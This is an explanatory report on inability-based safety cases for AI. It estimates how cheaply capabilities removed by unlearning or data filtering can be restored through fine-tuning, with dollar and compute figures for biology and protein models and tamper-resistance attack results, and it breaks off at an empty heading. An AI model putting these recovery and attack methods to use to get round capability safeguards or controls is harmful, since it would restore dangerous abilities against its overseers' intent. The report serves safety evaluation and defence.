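# Inability safety cases based on the cost of reacquiring a removed capability

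## What does an inability argument claim once a removed capability can be bought back?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The simplest kind for an AI system is an inability argument, which is the claim that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. For example, a model with no knowledge of how to grow pathogens cannot teach anyone to grow them. A model may lack an ability because it never acquired it or because its developer removed it, either by leaving the relevant material out of the training data or by altering the model afterwards. Experiments show that people with access to a model can usually restore a removed ability, and that doing so took few resources in the cases measured. An inability argument about a removed ability therefore becomes an argument about the resources needed to restore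 it, and its strength depends on who would have to supply them, what kind they are, and over what period they would be needed.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and car makers, hospitals and others have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people.

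### Inability among the arguments for safety

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, which stands for monitoring, isolation and similar restrictions on an AI system. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber does not steal. In a deference argument, a credible judge, the head of the security service, vouches for the diamond's safety.

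Inability in this sense is a strong claim because it has to hold in any setting the system could realistically reach, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, and after open release with every restriction removed. In the supporting argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists strategies for causing the harm and designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer then fine-tunes the system on the tasks (trains it further, for example on records of people doing them) and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has, and that the red team finds strategies about as well as real attackers would.

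The argument must also show that the system will stay incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. This is the hardest step to support when a capability has been removed, because modification is how people restore it. Clymer and colleagues noted that anyone can train an openly released model on new data. They proposed either continuing to monitor capabilities after release, which requires secure weights (the numbers that make up the model), or forecasting capabilities and showing a comfortable margin of safety.

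### From risk model to test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It leaves novel kinds of attack to monitoring after release and divides the familiar kinds into risk models, each with a threat actor, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The paper recommends that developers start with the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

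Nobody can run such an attack as a test, so the template uses two suites of proxy tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string, and a script can score them. To give the scores a scale, evaluators ideally measure how a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, perform with only internet search. They then test the system, alone or together with human participants. The inability claim holds if the system does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

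A low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough, or that the system underperformed on purpose. In the template, how hard they must try depends on the threat actor. Limited effort is enough if the risk model assumes an unskilled attacker, but a sophisticated attacker calls for the best available prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Even that may fall short, because a state might have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. The word "cannot" in the template therefore already assumed something about the attacker's resources, without quantifying them.

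### Why the leading models no longer qualify

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped write the template, warned that it suits low-capability systems. The institute wrote that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the thresholds begin to matter.

Anthropic's models have since gone through this change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it added protections as a precaution. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Its one remaining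 inability claim in this field, made "with some uncertainty", was that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Reviewers at MCNAIR noted that this finding depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. In a report from the same month, quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, the company wrote that the models of 2025 were "well below" the point of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain".

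Anthropic no longer argues from inability in cybersecurity. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. The November successors are a single underlying model under two names, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow its general release. Relying on safeguards in this way is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument.

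A developer who could remove only the dangerous biology capabilities from such a model could again argue that it is unable to help with a biological weapon, however capable it is in other areas.

### Taking a capability out

In data filtering, the developer removes material on the dangerous subject from the training data before training the model. Most leading laboratories do this in some basic form, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), partly because a capability is extremely hard to remove once the model has learned it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that filtering works only if the developer finds almost all the relevant data, and that a model may still work out the harmful part from harmless material. Unlearning happens after training, often by fine-tuning the model away from what it knew, but fine-tuning is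 also the most direct way to teach the knowledge again.

Under the strict definition in *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", unlearning succeeds completely when the altered model is practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the usual efficient unlearning methods, which are local, cannot achieve this.

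*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a different criterion. Its "gold standard" is that restoring the capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. The researchers consider this out of reach for now, but think that merely raising the cost of restoration would still reduce risk, particularly for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's interface.

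This standard uses the right unit, but it gives a ratio, and a safety case needs an amount. If teaching the dangerous subject to a model that never learned it costs $3,000, even perfect removal gives only $3,000 of protection, which is no obstacle to most attackers. If creating the capability costs $50 million and an imperfect method leaves a tenth of that cost in place, the method falls far short of the gold standard, but the remaining $5 million would stop many of the people a developer worries about. The retraining definition has the same problem, because a model can match its retrained counterpart exactly and still learn the subject quickly.

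### From "cannot" to "cannot for less than C"

The amount that matters is the reacquisition cost: the least that a given actor must spend to bring the model to a stated level of the capability. Usually that level, the recovery criterion, is the score of an otherwise identical model from which nobody removed anything. For an actor *a* and a level *k*,

C(a, k) = the minimum of c(r, a, k) over all routes r in R(a),

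where R(a) is the set of routes open to that actor and c(r, a, k) is what the actor pays to reach level *k* by route *r*. Fine-tuning is one route. Others are retrieval (the model looks up documents while it works), notes that an agent stores for its own later use, and reasoning from the knowledge that remains. A developer who makes fine-tuning a thousand times dearer has gained nothing against an actor who can attach a textbook.

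Reacquiring a removed capability takes resources such as compute, data, skill and time, and an actor cannot always use money to make up for a shortage of one with more of another. For example, a wealthy group may have nobody who can assemble the training data. When the resources cannot be exchanged, there is no single minimum cost, and the argument instead claims that every way of reacquiring the capability requires more of at least one resource than the actor has.

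Once a removed capability can be bought back, an inability argument claims that every route to restoring it costs at least some amount C, rather than that no route exists. Finding one cheaper route refutes this claim, but a failed attack gives it only limited support, because tests can only set an upper bound on the cost. The same model may satisfy the claim for an amateur but not for a state. The argument also depends on the price of computing power and on the cost of the outside option, which is the cheapest way to get the same capability without the model. Both can fall while the model stays the same. If the outside option costs less than C, an attacker has no reason to restore the capability, and the model adds little to the danger.

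The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a precedent for this kind of bounded claim. They make an inability argument for a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 computing operations. The argument includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and another for further training, set at 10% of the original training compute, or 10^25 operations. Once the buffers are used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The sketch limits how far the model may change before the argument lapses, but it includes no adversary and doesn't address who could afford to change the model that far.

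### Three claims and three settings

When an actor might try to restore a removed capability, a developer can make three different claims about that capability. Each claim must specify four things before anyone can check it.

| | Budget claim | Slack claim | Detection claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Every attacker in a named class, such as lone amateurs or criminal groups | The deployed agent, with any copies it can direct | A customer of the developer, or a deployed agent |
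| Resource | Money, compute, data, skill and time | Compute, storage, tool use and working time within the agent's permissions | Activity that leaves a trace, such as uploads, training jobs and long series of queries |
| Threshold | The cost exceeds the most that any such attacker would plausibly spend | The cost exceeds the agent's slack, the resources it can use without anyone asking what they were for | Someone notices and stops the attempt before the capability reaches the recovery criterion |
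| Period | From release for as long as the model remains worth attacking | The whole deployment, including progress that the agent saves between tasks | As long as the monitoring runs and people act on its alarms |
| Main setting | Published weights | An agent at work inside an organisation | A model served by its developer |

When weights are published, anyone can download, run and modify them, and the argument rests on the budget claim alone. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines or take the model back. Goemans and colleagues observe that copies of an open model keep circulating, so its safety case needs more foresight. C(a, k) must exceed the budget B(a) for every attacker *a* in the class throughout the period. The claim fails if even one attacker has a large enough budget, or if the cost falls within an attacker's budget for even one year.

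When the developer serves the model, customers have fewer ways to reacquire the capability. They can write prompts, attach documents and perhaps submit data to a fine-tuning service, and the developer can monitor all of this. The detection claim is therefore that the developer can notice and respond in less time than reacquisition takes, on every route the customer can afford. If someone steals the weights, the previous setting applies instead, so the argument also has to assume that the weights are secure.

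An agent inside an organisation differs from both, because the agent itself may be the one that restores the capability. It has no resources of its own and uses what the organisation already lets it use. As part of legitimate work, it may read internal documents, keep notes and start computing jobs. The slack claim is that C(agent, k) exceeds the share of these resources the agent could divert without being questioned. The amount diverted can add up if the agent can save partial progress. An agent could also restore the capability without bad intent. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that could not develop a biological weapon until it trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and inferred the steps it was missing. If the slack claim fails, the organisation can still fall back on detection.

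### Inability or safeguard?

Researchers disagree, mostly by implication, about whether an argument based on removing a capability still counts as an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards", so the answer depends on whether removal is a safeguard. Shah and colleagues treat it as one. They list capability suppression among the measures that support a control safety case, and they advise evaluators to bound the risk by testing models without any mitigations that suppress capabilities. Under that rule, unlearning could never support an inability argument, because evaluators would test the model as it was before unlearning. The rule is hard to apply to data filtering, because no unfiltered version of the model exists unless the developer trains one for comparison.

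Clymer and colleagues also classify filtering and unlearning as control. Their scheme involves more than removal, because after erasing the dangerous facts, developers keep checking whether the system has relearned them, and then reset its memory or erase the facts again. This is close to the detection claim, and calling it control seems right.

Inability arguments, however, have involved effort from the start. Goemans and colleagues match the evaluators' effort to the threat actor's, and Shah and colleagues say capability testing should use about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". Passing such a test shows only that the model cannot do the task with that much effort, and a budget claim states the amount as an explicit figure.

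A reasonable way to sort the three claims is to ask which would still hold if the developer closed down on the day of release. The budget claim would, because it depends on the weights and the attackers' means and doesn't require anyone to keep anything running. It is therefore still an inability argument, though a weaker one than in the example of the infant and the diamond. The detection claim fails when monitoring stops, so it is a control argument. The slack claim is partly each, because the cost is a property of the model but the slack depends on permissions and accounting that the organisation must maintain. Such mixtures are normal, and the AI Security Institute expects that arguments from safeguards will usually rest on some claims about inability.

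Safety engineers would instead distinguish eliminating a hazard from reducing its likelihood or severity. Feakins and colleagues make this distinction, and they doubt that developers can fully design out dangerous knowledge at the scale of modern training data. By that standard, all three cost claims are claims of risk reduction. Each leaves a residual risk from actors who can pay to reacquire the capability, and the developer has to document that risk and name someone who accepts it.

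Whether an argument is labeled inability or control affects what a reviewer asks to see. For an inability argument, the reviewer examines capability tests and the effort put into them. Clymer and colleagues treat secured weights as a prerequisite for control arguments. If a developer labels a detection claim an inability argument, the reviewer may never ask whether anyone could steal the model.

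## What does it cost to restore a removed capability?

In every study where the cost can be estimated in dollars, fine-tuning to restore the capability took less than $100 of rented computing time. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, and the models were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The cost also depended heavily on how the capability was removed. Fine-tuning that cost less than a cent has reversed most of the effect of unlearning, while fine-tuning the larger models trained on filtered data cost tens of dollars.

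Researchers fine-tune a model that lacks the capability on material about the missing subject and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to match the model's ordinary counterpart. They measure the amount in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) or in floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual calculations that the hardware performs). An exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOPs.

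### Unlearning

The early evidence concerns RMU, an unlearning method that trains a model until its internal activity on hazardous text resembles random noise, while preserving its activity on other text. Its developers published it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects restored most of the lost capability. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

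Newer unlearning methods have had similar trouble. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested MaxEnt, which pushes a model's predictions on text about the unwanted subject towards random guessing. They used models with 800 million parameters. Fine-tuning these on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, including virology and cybersecurity, reversed most of the unlearning. One pass through that much text takes a modern data-centre chip about seven seconds.

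The paper is mainly about a different technique, which steers what a model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module that the developer can later delete. Models with deleted modules withstood the same fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues did not measure what full recovery would take in either case. They describe their budget as that of a limited adversary and expect that more data or compute would partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

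*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents a method that locates the parts of a model that a capability depends on and edits only those. It lowered the average WMDP score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.1% to 38.9% (guessing gives 25%) and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. The capability returned more slowly than after other unlearning methods, but strong enough fine-tuning still restored part of it.

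### Two models with the same outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether even ideal unlearning, which leaves a model behaving as if it had never seen the unwanted material, would last. They trained two models to reproduce the outputs of an "oracle", a model that had never seen that material. One of the two had already learned the material, and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the oracle closely. When the researchers then fine-tuned both on the unwanted material, the model that had once learned it relearned it within a few steps, while the other learned it much more slowly, as the oracle did.

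Training on outputs changes the weights only until the outputs match the target. A small adjustment that keeps stored knowledge from reaching the output is enough to produce a match. The knowledge remains in the weights, so later fine-tuning only has to reverse that adjustment. A model that started from random weights has no such knowledge stored, even if its outputs are the same, so fine-tuning must build the capability from scratch.

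An evaluator who compares outputs cannot tell whether restoring a removed capability would take a little training or a lot. This also weakens the standard that an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a retrained one. If evaluators apply that standard to outputs alone, a model can pass and still relearn the subject in a few training steps.

Lee and colleagues turned the result into a method. They unlearn a capability in the usual way, damage a copy of the weights with random noise, and then train that copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining would. The tests used small models, and it is unclear whether the same proportion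 would hold for large ones.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the largest language models with filtered training data in these measurements. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a classifier, which could reinstate them.

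Filtering lowered scores on WMDP's biology questions with no apparent loss in unrelated areas. On the questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, the latter no better than chance. An attacker would have to close these gaps of 8 to 12 percentage points.

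O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the removed capability by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers related to biological threats for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This attack was longer than those in the ten earlier studies they compared it with, four of which had stopped after 20 steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

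The two kinds of protection also required different data to undo. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, much as ten unrelated examples had undone RMU. The same text did nothing to restore the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. An attacker needs material on that subject to restore it, but can undo most post-training methods without such material.

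### What the 305 million tokens bought

Two papers describe this attack in ways that seem to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) says that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

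The number is the length of the attack, which the researchers stopped after two passes through the available papers. *Deep Ignorance* does not present it as the point at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, and the later paper treats it as an upper limit on the training needed to recover the capability. "Resist" is a matter of degree in this literature, so a model whose score rises slowly throughout the attack has resisted it, even if its final score is close to the unfiltered model's.

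The figure of 305 million tokens is most safely read as the size of the largest attack tried, since the amount of training needed for full recovery is not established. The difference matters less for a safety case than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues say that 305 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. An attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500 in compute, although it would need more papers or many more passes through the same ones. O'Brien and colleagues also think other attacks would probably work better, and other researchers have since challenged the result.

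### Filtering against unlearning at the same scale

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares the two approaches on the same models, which have 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and uses medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It tests three kinds of filter. One drops whole documents, one keeps the documents but does not train the model to predict the medical words in them, and one replaces those words with a placeholder. The capability counts as recovered when the model's prediction error on medical text falls to that of the unfiltered model.

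At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Leaving medical words out of the training objective took 3 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and replacing them with placeholders took 13 times as many. RMU looked like the most thorough method before the fine-tuning attack, when its prediction error was about three times that of the model trained with placeholders, but most of this error disappeared within a few steps. A model's performance just after removal is therefore a poor guide to how much training it takes to restore the capability.

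The paper's best-known figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, can mislead for the same reason. It means the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicts medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The figure measures how much the filter removed, not how much compute an attacker would need to put the knowledge back.

Document filtering had an advantage of only 1.5 times in the medical study, much smaller than the factor of more than ten in *Deep Ignorance*. The two factors are not directly comparable, because the studies differ in their subjects, the unlearning methods they compare against and their recovery criteria. Leakage may also explain part of the gap. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to remove too much rather than too little, and it caught about 98% of the relevant documents in tests. In the medical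 study, the document filter removed 18% of documents, although about 77% contained at least one medical word. Much of the medical text that remained was scattered through documents on other subjects, and a model that has learned from it has less to relearn.

### A full recovery with a price

The clearest measurement of full recovery comes from Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence much as text models learn to predict missing words. Biologists use these models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The developers of two prominent biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already excluded viral data from training as a safeguard.

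The group trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and tested them at intervals. They counted a model as recovered at the first test where it matched or beat the unfiltered model of the same size. Because recovery could have happened any time since the previous test, they give each cost as a range.

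Restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral sequences took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, which the paper converts to $47 to $79. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model only four times. Restoring its ability to predict the effects of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs. Smaller models needed less compute. Restoring sequence prediction took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters, and models with 35 million or fewer had already recovered by the first test, after less than 0.04 exaFLOPs.

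The result also depends heavily on which viruses the criterion covers. The sequence-prediction figures cover unclassified viruses and those that infect bacteria. For pathogens on biosecurity control lists, the 650-million-parameter model recovered after only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs. For influenza A, it had recovered by the first test, at no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs. An attacker interested in one dangerous family may therefore need much less compute than the headline figure. A safety case should base its recovery criterion on the part of the subject that could do harm, because an average over everything the filter removed can overstate the compute an attacker needs.

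The recovered models were close to full substitutes for the unfiltered ones. After further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, their correlations with new measurements differed by at most 0.005. Recovery made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse, but at 650 million parameters this loss was less than a tenth of the gap in viral performance that fine-tuning had closed. Recovery was less complete for some individual experiments than for the average, with shortfalls of up to 0.136 in correlation at the end of fine-tuning.

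### From compute to dollars

Converting compute into money takes three assumptions: the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed that the training run achieves, and the hourly rent. The formula is

cost = F / (u × R × 3600) × p,

where F is the number of operations, u the utilisation, R the peak speed in operations per second and p the price per hour. Maiwald and colleagues assume an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, at 34% utilisation and $4 an hour. For the upper end of their range, 24 × 10^18 operations divided by 0.34 × 989 × 10^12 gives about 71,400 seconds. That is just under 20 hours, or $79.

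The same method gives a check on *Deep Ignorance*. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning the model's 6.86 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs. At the same speed and price, this would take 10.4 hours and cost about $41. Maiwald and colleagues estimated $50 from the running time that *Deep Ignorance* reports and a price of $5 an hour for a newer chip. The assumptions hardly matter when the costs are this low. If utilisation were 40%, the most expensive protein run would cost $67, and if the rent were $10 an hour it would cost just under $200.

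The table gives the results. The token counts for the protein models and the compute for the language models are calculated from the sizes and step counts in the papers.

| Study | Model and removal method | What fine-tuning achieved | Tokens | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Cost | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 7B, RMU unlearning | Most of the capability restored | 10 examples | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
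| Roland and colleagues | 800M, MaxEnt unlearning | Most of the unlearning reversed | About 0.5M per pass | 0.0025 per pass | Under $0.01 per pass | 0.003% |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8B, three kinds of filter | Full recovery on medical text | 1.5, 3 and 13 times as many as for RMU | Ratios only | Ratios only | Ratios only |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B, document filtering | Longest attack tried, full recovery not established | 305M | 12.6 | $41–50 | 0.055% |
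| Maiwald and colleagues | 3B protein model, filtering | Full recovery, sequence prediction | 790M–1.31B | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |
| Same | 3B protein model, filtering | Full recovery, mutation effects | 260–390M | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 | 0.08–0.12% |
| Same | 650M protein model, filtering | Full recovery, sequence prediction | 920M–1.05B | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| Same | 650M protein model, filtering | Full recovery, listed pathogens | 260–390M | 1.2–1.7 | $4–6 | 0.08–0.12% |
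| Same | 150M protein model, filtering | Full recovery, sequence prediction | 260–390M | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |

The last column shows how far even the filtered models are from the standard Shah and colleagues proposed, if the whole training run counts as the cost of creating the capability. That comparison is too demanding, because a model that already knows general biology needs much less than a full training run to learn one more part of it. *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study both fine-tuned models that had seen little or nothing of the removed subject, so their costs may already be close to the cost of teaching the subject to a model that never learned it. If so, better removal would raise those costs very little.

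For someone with the training data and the skill to use it, restoring a removed capability costs no more than training the model again without the filter, whatever the method of removal. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 chip-hours, or about $62,500 at $4 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, training the largest protein model would cost about $19,000.

The percentages can't reliably be applied to a frontier model's training budget, because the share of training needed for recovery changes with model size and the direction differs between studies. Larger models needed a smaller share in the medical study but a larger share for sequence prediction in the protein study.

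### What the figures leave out

The dollar figures cover one successful run on rented hardware. They exclude the pay of whoever runs it, failed attempts, and testing to check whether the capability has returned. The medical study, for example, tried several training settings for each model and reported the one that recovered fastest. An outsider would also have to find good settings, though even ten failed runs at the highest price in the table would add less than $800. It is harder to put a dollar figure on skill. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model at all, and more money for compute would not help them.

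Data is probably the largest missing cost for language models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that a good collection of fine-tuning material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. That would be hundreds of times the price of the compute. Their attack avoided this expense by using an existing collection of 24,453 papers, including papers used to write the WMDP test questions. A real attacker would have no collection matched so closely to the goal, and dangerous material may be harder to find than these proxies. But nobody has measured how much worse an attack becomes with cheaper data. A collection also needs to be assembled only once, and if it leaks or is published, later attackers pay only for the compute.

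For protein models this cost is close to zero, since most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues also restored part of the capability without any viral data. They trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and this closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model in predictions for viral mutations on one set of viral measurements and 33% on a second. Controlling access to viral data would therefore raise the cost of full recovery, but partial recovery would still be possible at a lower cost.

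A safety case also has to use the lowest cost across all routes to restoring the capability, and fine-tuning is only one of them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information well when a relevant passage was provided in context, which requires no training.

Finally, a recovered model is only as capable as its unfiltered counterpart, and the counterparts in these experiments were weak. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored about 43% on questions where O'Brien and colleagues measured 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that anyone could already download. An attacker who wanted this knowledge would have had no reason to spend even $50 restoring the filtered model.

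## Can a measured cost be trusted as a minimum?

A safety case needs a lower limit on the cost of reacquiring a capability, but a successful recovery sets only an upper limit. For example, the $79 protein-model recovery shows that the cheapest way to restore that capability costs at most $79, and possibly far less.

If T is the set of routes that testers have tried, out of all those open to an actor *a*, then

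C(a, k) ≤ the minimum of c(r, a, k) over the routes r in T that reached level k.

More testing can lower the lowest measured cost but never raise it, so incomplete testing can only make a model look safer than it is. Failed attacks do not correct this error. If testers fine-tune a model for 100 steps and the capability does not return, they learn only that this attack, with this data and these settings, takes more than 100 steps. The same attack with a higher learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) might take 20.

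### What happens when outsiders test a defence

Researchers who propose an unlearning method often test it only briefly. Das and Roy stopped one of their fine-tuning tests after 100 steps. They used the same amount of data and the same settings for all three model families, which makes comparisons between unlearning methods fair, but an attacker would adjust the settings until something worked. The relearning tests in *BLADE* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, were limited in scale and used a single random seed because the evaluation software supported adversarial tests for only one dataset.

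Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers who propose new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other people attack these defences, the best last for several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Still, Casper and colleagues conclude that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods, including some designed specifically to resist tampering, within dozens of steps.

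Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, show how much the result depends on the attacker's effort. Their software runs nine kinds of attack on a model and tries 40 combinations of settings for each. They applied it to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

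Another experiment in the same study compared a weak attack with a strong one. The weak attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score of one attacked model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, every defended model in the experiment still scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weak attack would have concluded that Booster worked almost perfectly on Qwen3-8B.

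Hossain and colleagues tested refusal, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so getting it to answer should be easier than teaching a model something it never learned. Their scores therefore do not carry over to filtered models, but their finding about effort probably does, since the cost of fine-tuning a filtered model also depends on the settings.

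### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

A mathematical proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) examines an obvious basis for such a proof, the idea that a model with no information about a subject must be slow to learn it.

They begin by defining recovery time for a single attack A. An attack specifies which weights to train, the step size and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). The recovery time τ(θ, A) is the number of updates the attack needs before a model with weights θ reaches a chosen level of error on the attacker's data. For a family F of attacks,

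τ(θ, F) = the minimum of τ(θ, A) over all attacks A in F.

A guarantee is a lower bound on τ(θ, F), measured in updates, that holds for every model it covers. It has the same form as the reacquisition cost C(a, k), but it is in updates instead of money, and anyone who states it has to name the attacks.

Rosati and colleagues then construct a model that contains no information about the right answers but recovers in one update. Its input *x* is either +1 or −1, the right answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *a* times *x*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One update with step size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, which makes every answer correct. Perfect data filtering could also have produced this model, if *a* started at zero and no harmful example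 ever changed it. The absence of information therefore cannot, on its own, guarantee that recovery takes more than one update.

The example is artificial because the input already contains the answer, but real filtered models can have a milder version of the same problem. Rosati and colleagues point out that harmless data can teach a model features that support a harmful task, even if the model has never seen an example of that task.

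A small change to the example shows that the amount of information a model contains about the answer doesn't determine how much training it needs to learn it. Suppose the output is *a* times *b* times *x*. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one update is again enough. If both are zero, gradient descent (the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce error) never makes any progress. Before training, both versions give the same outputs and contain no information about the answer.

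The researchers reproduced this effect by adding a small trainable component to a language model with 160 million parameters. They made fourteen versions that gave identical outputs and differed only in the scale of one set of internal weights. At full scale, the model typically reached the recovery threshold after the first update. At one-fiftieth of that scale it took about 306 updates, and at smaller scales it had not recovered after 500. For every version with a scale above zero, a suitably larger learning rate would eliminate the delay. A tester who kept the learning rate fixed would report that some of these models had not recovered after 500 updates, although an attacker could restore them almost at once.

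These results limit what a developer can prove from missing information alone, but Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. A valid proof would also have to show a limit on how much progress any permitted attack could make at each stage of training, which would require assumptions about step sizes and how the model's response to training changes as it learns.

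### The retest of *Deep Ignorance*

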